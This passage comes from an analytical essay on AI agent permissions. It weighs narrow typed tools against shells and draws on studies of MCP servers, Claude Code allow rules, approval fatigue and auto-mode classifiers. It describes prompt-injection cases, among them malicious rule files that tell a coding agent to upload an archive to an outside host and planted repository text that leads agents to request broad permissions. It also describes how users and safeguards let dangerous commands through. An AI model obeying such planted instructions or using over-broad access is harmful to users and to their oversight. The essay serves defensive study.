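In their running example, a user asks an agent to rename a function in a Python project. The rule file tells the agent to upload an archive to an outside host first. A language model translates this instruction into three permissions: read the archive, run the transfer program and connect to the host. Aletheia runs the task once with all three permissions and once with each one missing, so it needs four runs. Every run starts from the same files, and the agent still sees the instruction to upload. The test for a permission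 p is:

```
unnecessary(p) =  the run with every permission passes the tests
             and  the run without p passes the tests
             and  removing p reduced what the agent could reach
```

The last condition covers overlapping permissions. If the agent may read a whole folder, removing its separate permission to read one file in that folder changes nothing, so a successful run wouldn't show that the agent didn't need the file.

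Aletheia flagged all 314 malicious rule files in the experiment and three of 85 harmless ones. Checking a harmless file took 44 seconds and cost $0.22 on average.

Shi and colleagues tested every file with one model, GPT-5.5, and one task, renaming a function. That task requires little more than editing the source, which the agent could always do, so almost any extra permission would look unnecessary. A rule about publishing releases could be flagged even if the agent needs it for a release. The researchers accept that a flag shows only that the tested task didn't need the permission, and they want to test each rule on the tasks it was written for.

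Aletheia also doesn't produce the smallest set of permissions. If two editing tools can do the same job, the task succeeds when only one is removed, so Aletheia marks both as unnecessary, although removing both would make the task fail. A failed run without a permission doesn't prove that the permission is necessary, since the agent may have planned badly.

A developer could use the same method to prune a list of tools, but testing 475 wrappers one at a time would take 476 runs for every task. Each task would also need an automatic test of success, which software projects often have but office tasks such as answering a complaint usually don't.

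Shi and colleagues also mention sandbox mining, an older method that records what a program accesses and turns the record into a policy. Choosing wrappers from logs works on the same principle, so it shows what a program used, which may be more than it needed.

### Adapting existing programs

Capsicum, which Watson, Anderson and colleagues presented in 2010, added capability-based isolation to Unix. Existing programs such as `cp` open files by name, so a developer has to change them, or add code around them, before they can work with only the open files they are given. The sandboxes in the Brown design require similar changes to each tool. Later systems, including Shill and capweave, enforce capability policies on programs or generate the policies automatically.

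### Sharing the work

A facade is a set of typed functions that exposes only chosen operations of an existing service. If many companies need the same facade, they could share the work of writing and checking it. GitHub Next's *Agent Functions* proposes a public registry for this purpose. Each entry defines a task with typed inputs and outputs, the permissions it needs, and tests that every implementation must pass. A small virtual machine enforces the permissions when the function runs.

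In the proposal's example, an agent answers a public GitHub issue using five functions that read the issue, sanitise it, classify it, write a reply and post it. Only the last function can write to GitHub, and the agent coordinating them never reads the issue's text. If the registry lacks a function the agent needs, an agent writes it and saves it provisionally for review.

GitHub Next expects small functions to be easier to review than whole libraries, which seems right, but it reports no measurements. Sharing functions should save the most effort on tasks that are the same everywhere, such as reading an issue. Each team still has to decide local questions, such as which domains an agent may change. If a model writes both a function and its list of permissions, the reviewer has to check that the code works and that the list isn't too broad.

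Companies can automate part of the auditing. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* describes mcp-sec-audit, the scanner that missed all seven JavaScript servers until it ran them. It searches code and tool descriptions for signs that a server can do things like run commands or write files, then suggests restrictions, such as read-only access to the folders the server needs. A company could run it on every proposed change and reject any that adds a critical risk.

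The scanner flagged 367 of 491 malicious tool descriptions, or 74.7%. The paper also claims a 100% detection rate, but that figure covers only samples with explicit signs of a risky power.

The scanner ran the nine deliberately vulnerable servers and gave five of them the same risk score, 60.7. One of the five had outdated packages, another had a misleading name, and two were open to prompt injection. Identical scores for such different faults suggest the scanner was reacting to something the servers had in common. The paper reports no false-positive rate, so it is unclear how many harmless servers would score just as high.

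### What the Model Context Protocol requires

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) makes wrappers easier to connect but leaves most of the security work to whoever writes them. Its *Specification* (2025) states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". Even the specification's "must" requirements are instructions to programmers, and a careless programmer can write a server that violates them.

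| Strength | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Must | Servers validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise outputs; clients distrust tool annotations unless they trust the server |
| Should | Clients ask the user to confirm sensitive operations and show the arguments before sending them |
| Hint | Whether a tool only reads, can destroy data, is safe to repeat, or deals with outside systems |

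In the Model Context Protocol, a server can attach optional hints, called annotations, to its tools. If a server leaves them out, clients are supposed to treat the tool as able to change and destroy data and reach outside systems. Many servers leave them out, and clients vary in how strictly they follow these cautious defaults. In a post on the protocol's blog, the maintainers write that annotations "aren't enforcement", since a server can label a tool read-only and delete files anyway (Model Context Protocol, 2026). They recommend network controls or a sandbox for anything that needs a guarantee. Proposals for richer annotations were still drafts in April 2026.

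The July 2026 revision lets a server list only the tools that the caller's login permits, so a company can maintain one server and show each agent a different set of tools.

The same revision begins to retire Roots, a feature that let a server ask the client which folders to work in. The Model Context Protocol recommends passing folders as tool arguments or setting them in the server's configuration instead. The model writes the tool arguments, so a folder passed that way is only a name, and the server must check it. Nothing the model writes can change a folder set in the configuration. SecurityWeek reports that Akamai, a network security company, thinks the revision leaves server developers and platform operators to make security decisions that were previously built into the protocol.

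### What a shell costs to run safely

Containing a shell also takes engineering work. Someone has to decide which folders, hosts and credentials go into the sandbox, which raises the same problem of predicting what a task needs. Anthropic had to build special proxies for its sandboxes, and the one that failed was code its engineers had written. Monitoring the agent's scripts also takes work.

Adam and colleagues point out that containers and virtual machines use a lot of computing resources and trap useful results along with harmful ones. Somebody has to build a safe way to get the useful results out, like the small mail program in the invoice example.

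If a command goes wrong partway through, someone has to find out what it changed and undo it. The Brown prototype runs shell commands under `try`, a program that holds their file changes in a temporary layer and checks them when the command ends. This can prevent a bad change to a file, but it can't undo an email that has already been sent. Typed tools can also leave a job half done, though their logs make it easier to see which operations went through.

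Wrappers take more work the more operations an agent needs, while the work a sandbox takes depends more on how many outside services the agent has to log in to. At two hours each, the four invoice tools would take a day to write, which is probably less time than setting up a well-secured sandbox with its own mail program. A coding agent needs a sandbox for its tests anyway, so any wrappers would be extra work.

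## Whether users and developers keep the tools narrow

A narrow tool set protects people only while it stays narrow. Suppose a supplier starts sending the invoice agent compressed folders, which `read_invoice` can't open. A developer could spend an afternoon extending the tool, or a few minutes adding one that runs commands, which would also handle the next unusual format.

An agent can end up with general execution in four ways. A user can install a tool that offers it, or allow more shell commands to run without approval. A developer can add a run-command tool for cases the other tools don't cover. A vendor can include one in the product from the start. Published figures relate to all four, but hardly any come from following the same agent over time.

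### Installing a terminal

Users of Claude's desktop application can install an extension that gives it a terminal on their own computer. The extension's directory entry, Anthropic's *Desktop Commander*, advertises "full terminal control" and lists 24 tools. Most do one job each, such as `read_file`, `create_directory` and `move_file`. But `start_process` starts a program, and `interact_with_process` communicates with it while it runs. The limits of the other 22 tools therefore hardly matter, because a program can also read, move and change files.

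The entry has a button for adding the extension to Claude and suggests Gmail and Google Drive as related connectors. A user who also adds Gmail creates a path from strangers' emails, through the model, to a terminal. Anthropic tells users to choose only developers they trust, because it doesn't control the tools and can't verify that they won't change. The entry shows how easily a user can add a terminal, but it doesn't give the number of installations.

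In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute collected 177,436 tools from public MCP servers created between November 2024 and February 2026. A language model labelled each server as narrow if it gave access to a constrained environment, such as one company's API, and as general if it gave access to an open-ended one, such as the web or a whole computer. Developers mostly published narrow servers. General servers stayed at about 21% of those published, but their share of monthly downloads rose from 41% to 50%.

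Stein attributes that growth mainly to tools that control a browser or a computer's screen, and only a small part of the early rise of tools that take actions to command-line tools. A browser tool can do plenty of harm, but it isn't a shell. The categories are also blurry. Stein's example of a server that controls a computer through mouse clicks is Desktop Commander, whose directory entry lists no tool for clicking. Human experts who checked the narrow and general labels agreed with the model 72% of the time.

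Downloads are also a rough measure of use. They count installations, so a coding agent that installs a server on every new virtual machine adds many downloads, while a connector that a company hosts remotely may add none. Only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers had download figures. Stein thinks the data may mostly reflect what developers try out, not what they run routinely. Downloads may also understate the use of shells, since someone whose coding agent already has a shell doesn't need to download one.

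### Widening an allow rule

Claude Code comes with a shell, and users set rules for which commands it can run without approval. For example, the rule `Bash(python:*)` lets it run any Python program without asking. UpGuard (2026), a security company, collected 18,470 settings files that hold these rules from public GitHub repositories.

| Rule in the file | What it lets the agent do without asking | Share of files |
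|---|---|---|
| `find` | Search for files, and start other programs on them | 29.0% |
| `rm` | Delete files permanently | 22.2% |
| `curl` | Fetch data from any address or send data to it | 21.3% |
| `git push` | Publish changes to a shared repository | 19.7% |
| Python | Run any Python program | 14.5% |
| Node.js | Run any JavaScript program | 14.4% |
| `bash` | Run any shell command | 2.6% |
| Any deny rule | Nothing: it forbids something | 1.1% |

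Few people allowed `bash` by name. More than five times as many allowed Python, which gives the agent much the same power. UpGuard thinks many users who allowed tools like `find` didn't realise that these tools can run other commands.

Developers usually keep these files out of shared repositories, so the people in the sample, who published theirs, may be less careful than average. Someone who answers every prompt by hand may have no saved rules and so no file to find. Both effects would make broad rules look more common than they are. However, the count misses rules saved in other settings files. UpGuard sometimes refers to files as users, although one person can own several, and it has a reason to stress the danger because it sells security products.

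Anthropic, which can see its users' settings directly, reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that 49.5% of active command-line users in June 2026 had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and that this share was growing by about a percentage point a week. 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python or Node.js, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent. The report doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with a rule. The share of active users who let the agent run arbitrary code without approval is 48% in the first case and about 24% in the second.

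Either figure is high. 62% of users had at some point switched off the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. Anthropic published these numbers to justify replacing the prompts with an automatic check, so it had a reason to choose unflattering ones. Still, they show the same pattern as UpGuard's numbers and come from a much better sample.

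Sometimes the agent proposes the broad rule. When a user keeps approving similar commands, Claude Code offers to save a rule, and UpGuard notes that this rule may cover a command with any arguments. In *From Approval to Abuse* (2026), Yang, Zhang and colleagues found that text planted in a repository can also lead a coding agent to request a broad, reusable permission that its task doesn't need. They didn't test whether real users would approve the request.

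None of this shows that people abandon narrow tools, because Claude Code's users had a shell from the start and its permission rules only determine which commands they must approve. Someone who allowed all of Python to run one test script might have been happy with a `run_tests` tool if the product had offered one.

### Why people stop reading the prompts

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents, then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. One interviewee sometimes turned permission prompts off altogether because having to click something every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster". Another said there were too many requests to go through.

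In the survey, 47.7% believed they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The researchers recruited through their own contacts and social media, so these percentages may not hold for developers in general. People also probably overstate how careful they are.

In an experiment by Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers did coding work, and at one point in each session the company replaced the text of an approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. That decline looks like fatigue, but more than 80% of testers approved the command even early in a session, which suggests that fatigue isn't the main problem.

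The testers were working in a test environment, though, and not on their own projects. They might have refused permission more often if their own files had been at risk. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of respondents said they were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 30.8% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects.

In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported earlier. This doesn't prove that they are careless, because most commands are harmless. The comparison with plans is more telling, since users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. They evidently read some of what the agent shows them, although they may also reject a plan because they prefer a different one.

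Letting people set the rules beforehand may not help. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Yan compared approval of each action, automatic review by a model, and policies the participants wrote in advance about which consequences to allow. The policies blocked less overreach than either alternative. Participants set most of their rules to "ask", which postponed the decision until the agent was about to act, and they then explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions.

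This is a problem for any design that relies on someone's judgement when an agent's permissions are expanded. Progent did best with a security-conscious reviewer, but most of Yan's participants and Anthropic's testers were not security-conscious.

Nearly everyone in the survey (98.1%) was more comfortable granting read-only permissions, and 81.3% were more willing to grant access with a clearly bounded scope. A tool that can only read one folder may not need a prompt at all, so a product built from such tools could ask less often and leave users more attention for prompts about payments and deletions. Nobody seems to have tested whether users of such a product would keep its tools narrow.

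Inconvenience also discourages people from using sandboxes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes its sandbox as safe but high-maintenance, and says many users set up blanket rules for convenience.

### Adding a run-command tool for the leftovers

The best evidence that developers give up narrow tools is their own published accounts. Vercel replaced most of d0's tools with a shell, and Cloudflare moved from fixed tools to a server that runs code, both after finding narrower tools hard to maintain. But both companies were pleased with the result, and a team that regretted adding a shell would be less likely to write about it.

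Surveys of MCP servers cover many more developers but address the question less directly. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, analysed 8,060 servers and found that 11.2% contained code that could call sensitive functions. The presence of such code doesn't prove that an agent can trigger it. The group also covers much more than command execution, since 43% of it consisted of services related to authentication. The share of servers that run commands for a model could therefore be much lower than 11.2%.

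For *Exposed by Design* (2026), Padilla contacted live servers on the internet in July 2026. Among 640 confirmed servers, Padilla counted 687 tools that advertised shell execution, with names like `bash_execute` and `run_command`, and required no login. Padilla identified the tools from their names, descriptions and schemas and sent only harmless probes, so the figure counts what servers offer, not commands that ran.

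Padilla describes the servers rated critical as the ones with unauthenticated shell execution. In the largest of the four scans, 41 of 464 servers, or about 9%, had that rating. That share is probably a better guide than the count of 687 tools to how many developers had put a shell on the open internet, because a single server can offer several such tools.

In live tests, Padilla also found signs of command injection on 38 of the 414 servers that went through the full set of tests. Command injection is a flaw in which a server passes an argument unsafely to a shell or a database. The developers of these servers may have meant to write narrow tools and accidentally written broad ones. The automated tests rely on indirect clues such as error messages and response times, and Padilla verified by hand only the 68 vulnerabilities of all kinds that went into formal reports.

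Neither survey shows when or why a developer added the tool, so it might have been there from the first version. Many of Padilla's servers were probably experiments, since 41.6% of those in one scan had disappeared three days later. Padilla also couldn't reach servers that run on a user's own machine, and these may be the majority.

Developers might feel less pressure to add a catch-all tool as tools become faster to write. Stein found signs of help from AI coding agents in 62% of new MCP servers in February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025. If a coding agent can extend `read_invoice` in ten minutes, a developer has less reason to add a shell, although the agent can write a `run_command` tool just as quickly.

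### When the product comes with a shell

Users who never change their settings get the vendor's default. Claude Code's default used to be a shell that asked for approval. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode, in which a classifier reviews tool calls and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

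Claude Code's auto mode keeps the shell but ignores any allow rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as the one for Python, because commands that matched the rule would otherwise skip the classifier. The rules take effect again as soon as the user switches to another mode.

Anthropic's evidence favours the classifier over the average person. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment with the paid testers. Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. People chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

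An 89% block rate also means that 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands got through. The four invoice tools cannot run commands, so they would have stopped all 116. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

When Claude Code's users stopped reading prompts, Anthropic changed who checks the commands and left the agent able to run them. The switch is a poor example of reversion because Claude Code never had a narrow tool set to abandon. A coding product has good reason to keep the shell, because even a narrow tool that runs the tests lets the agent run arbitrary code. For a product that only handles mail and calendars, the same evidence that users tire of prompts could equally support removing the shell.

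### Where tools may stay narrow

Most published tools are narrow. In Stein's collection, 85.7% of tools belonged to servers for constrained environments, and these servers accounted for 54.6% of downloads over the whole period. Servers for business management, finance and customer service made up 14% of published servers. The number of servers that can make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, so developers are still writing purpose-built tools for jobs where a mistake costs money. Stein's data doesn't show whether the agents that use these tools also have a shell.

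Stein cites a survey of 306 practitioners that offers some support from inside companies. Of those who deploy agents, 68% restrict them, typically to no more than ten steps before a person intervenes. Finance and banking was among the most common fields. But limiting an agent's steps doesn't limit its tools, and an agent with a shell can delete a database in one step.

Customer-service agents are also likely to stay narrow because customers can't add tools or change permissions. Someone chatting with an airline's agent, for example, can't install Desktop Commander or edit an allow rule. Only the developer and the vendor can add tools, and a company can require a review before either does. With coding agents, by contrast, the person who finds the permission prompts annoying usually controls the settings too.

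Nearly all the evidence of widening comes from software developers. UpGuard and Anthropic studied users of a coding agent, Salerno and colleagues questioned software practitioners, and in Stein's data, software and IT servers account for 90% of downloads. This evidence does not establish that the tools of an insurance company's claims agent will also be widened.

Administrators with central control don't always keep tools narrow. Anthropic lets a company's administrators set the permission mode for everyone on the account, and it initially left auto mode off by default for enterprise customers to give them time to review it. One customer, Garner Health, used this control to make auto mode the default for all 550 employees, and no longer depends on manually maintained lists of approved commands. Another, Gusto, adopted auto mode because tired engineers were starting to bypass the permission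 checks entirely.

Vercel's d0 does office work, but its developers still replaced typed tools with a shell. That shell is sandboxed and separate from the database tool, so the agent gained general execution but little authority over anything that mattered. A count of agents with shells would group d0 with an agent that has a terminal on somebody's laptop.

### Measuring reversion directly

A direct measurement would start with agents that had only narrow tools at launch and check them again later. The graph used earlier to audit tool sets supplies a definition:

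```
started narrow:  at launch, no path leads from the model to
                 a code runner outside a sandbox
reverted:        at a later check, such a path exists
reversion rate:  agents that reverted / agents that started narrow
```

Any estimate of how often agents are given broader tools has to count the agents nobody writes about, such as a booking assistant that has kept the same six tools for two years. Each change should be recorded with its date, who made it, and the task that prompted it. Logs of how the agent then used the added access would show whether it needed all of it. For example, if an invoice agent used its new shell only to unpack compressed folders, one more narrow tool would have been enough.

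Some of this data already exists. Stein captured each MCP server only once and so couldn't see whether a narrow server later gained a run-command tool, but a researcher could check the old versions kept in public repositories. Anthropic could report how many users started without a broad rule, how many prompts they answered before adding one, and how many later removed it. Private agents in banks and call centres are harder to study, because the company or its auditor would have to keep dated copies of every tool list.

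An experiment could also test whether teams add shells because new narrow tools take too long to get. A large company could randomly choose half its teams and promise them any new narrow tool within a day of asking, while the rest wait as usual. If the teams with quick service added far fewer shells, the delay would be to blame, and the company could fix it without giving every agent a terminal.
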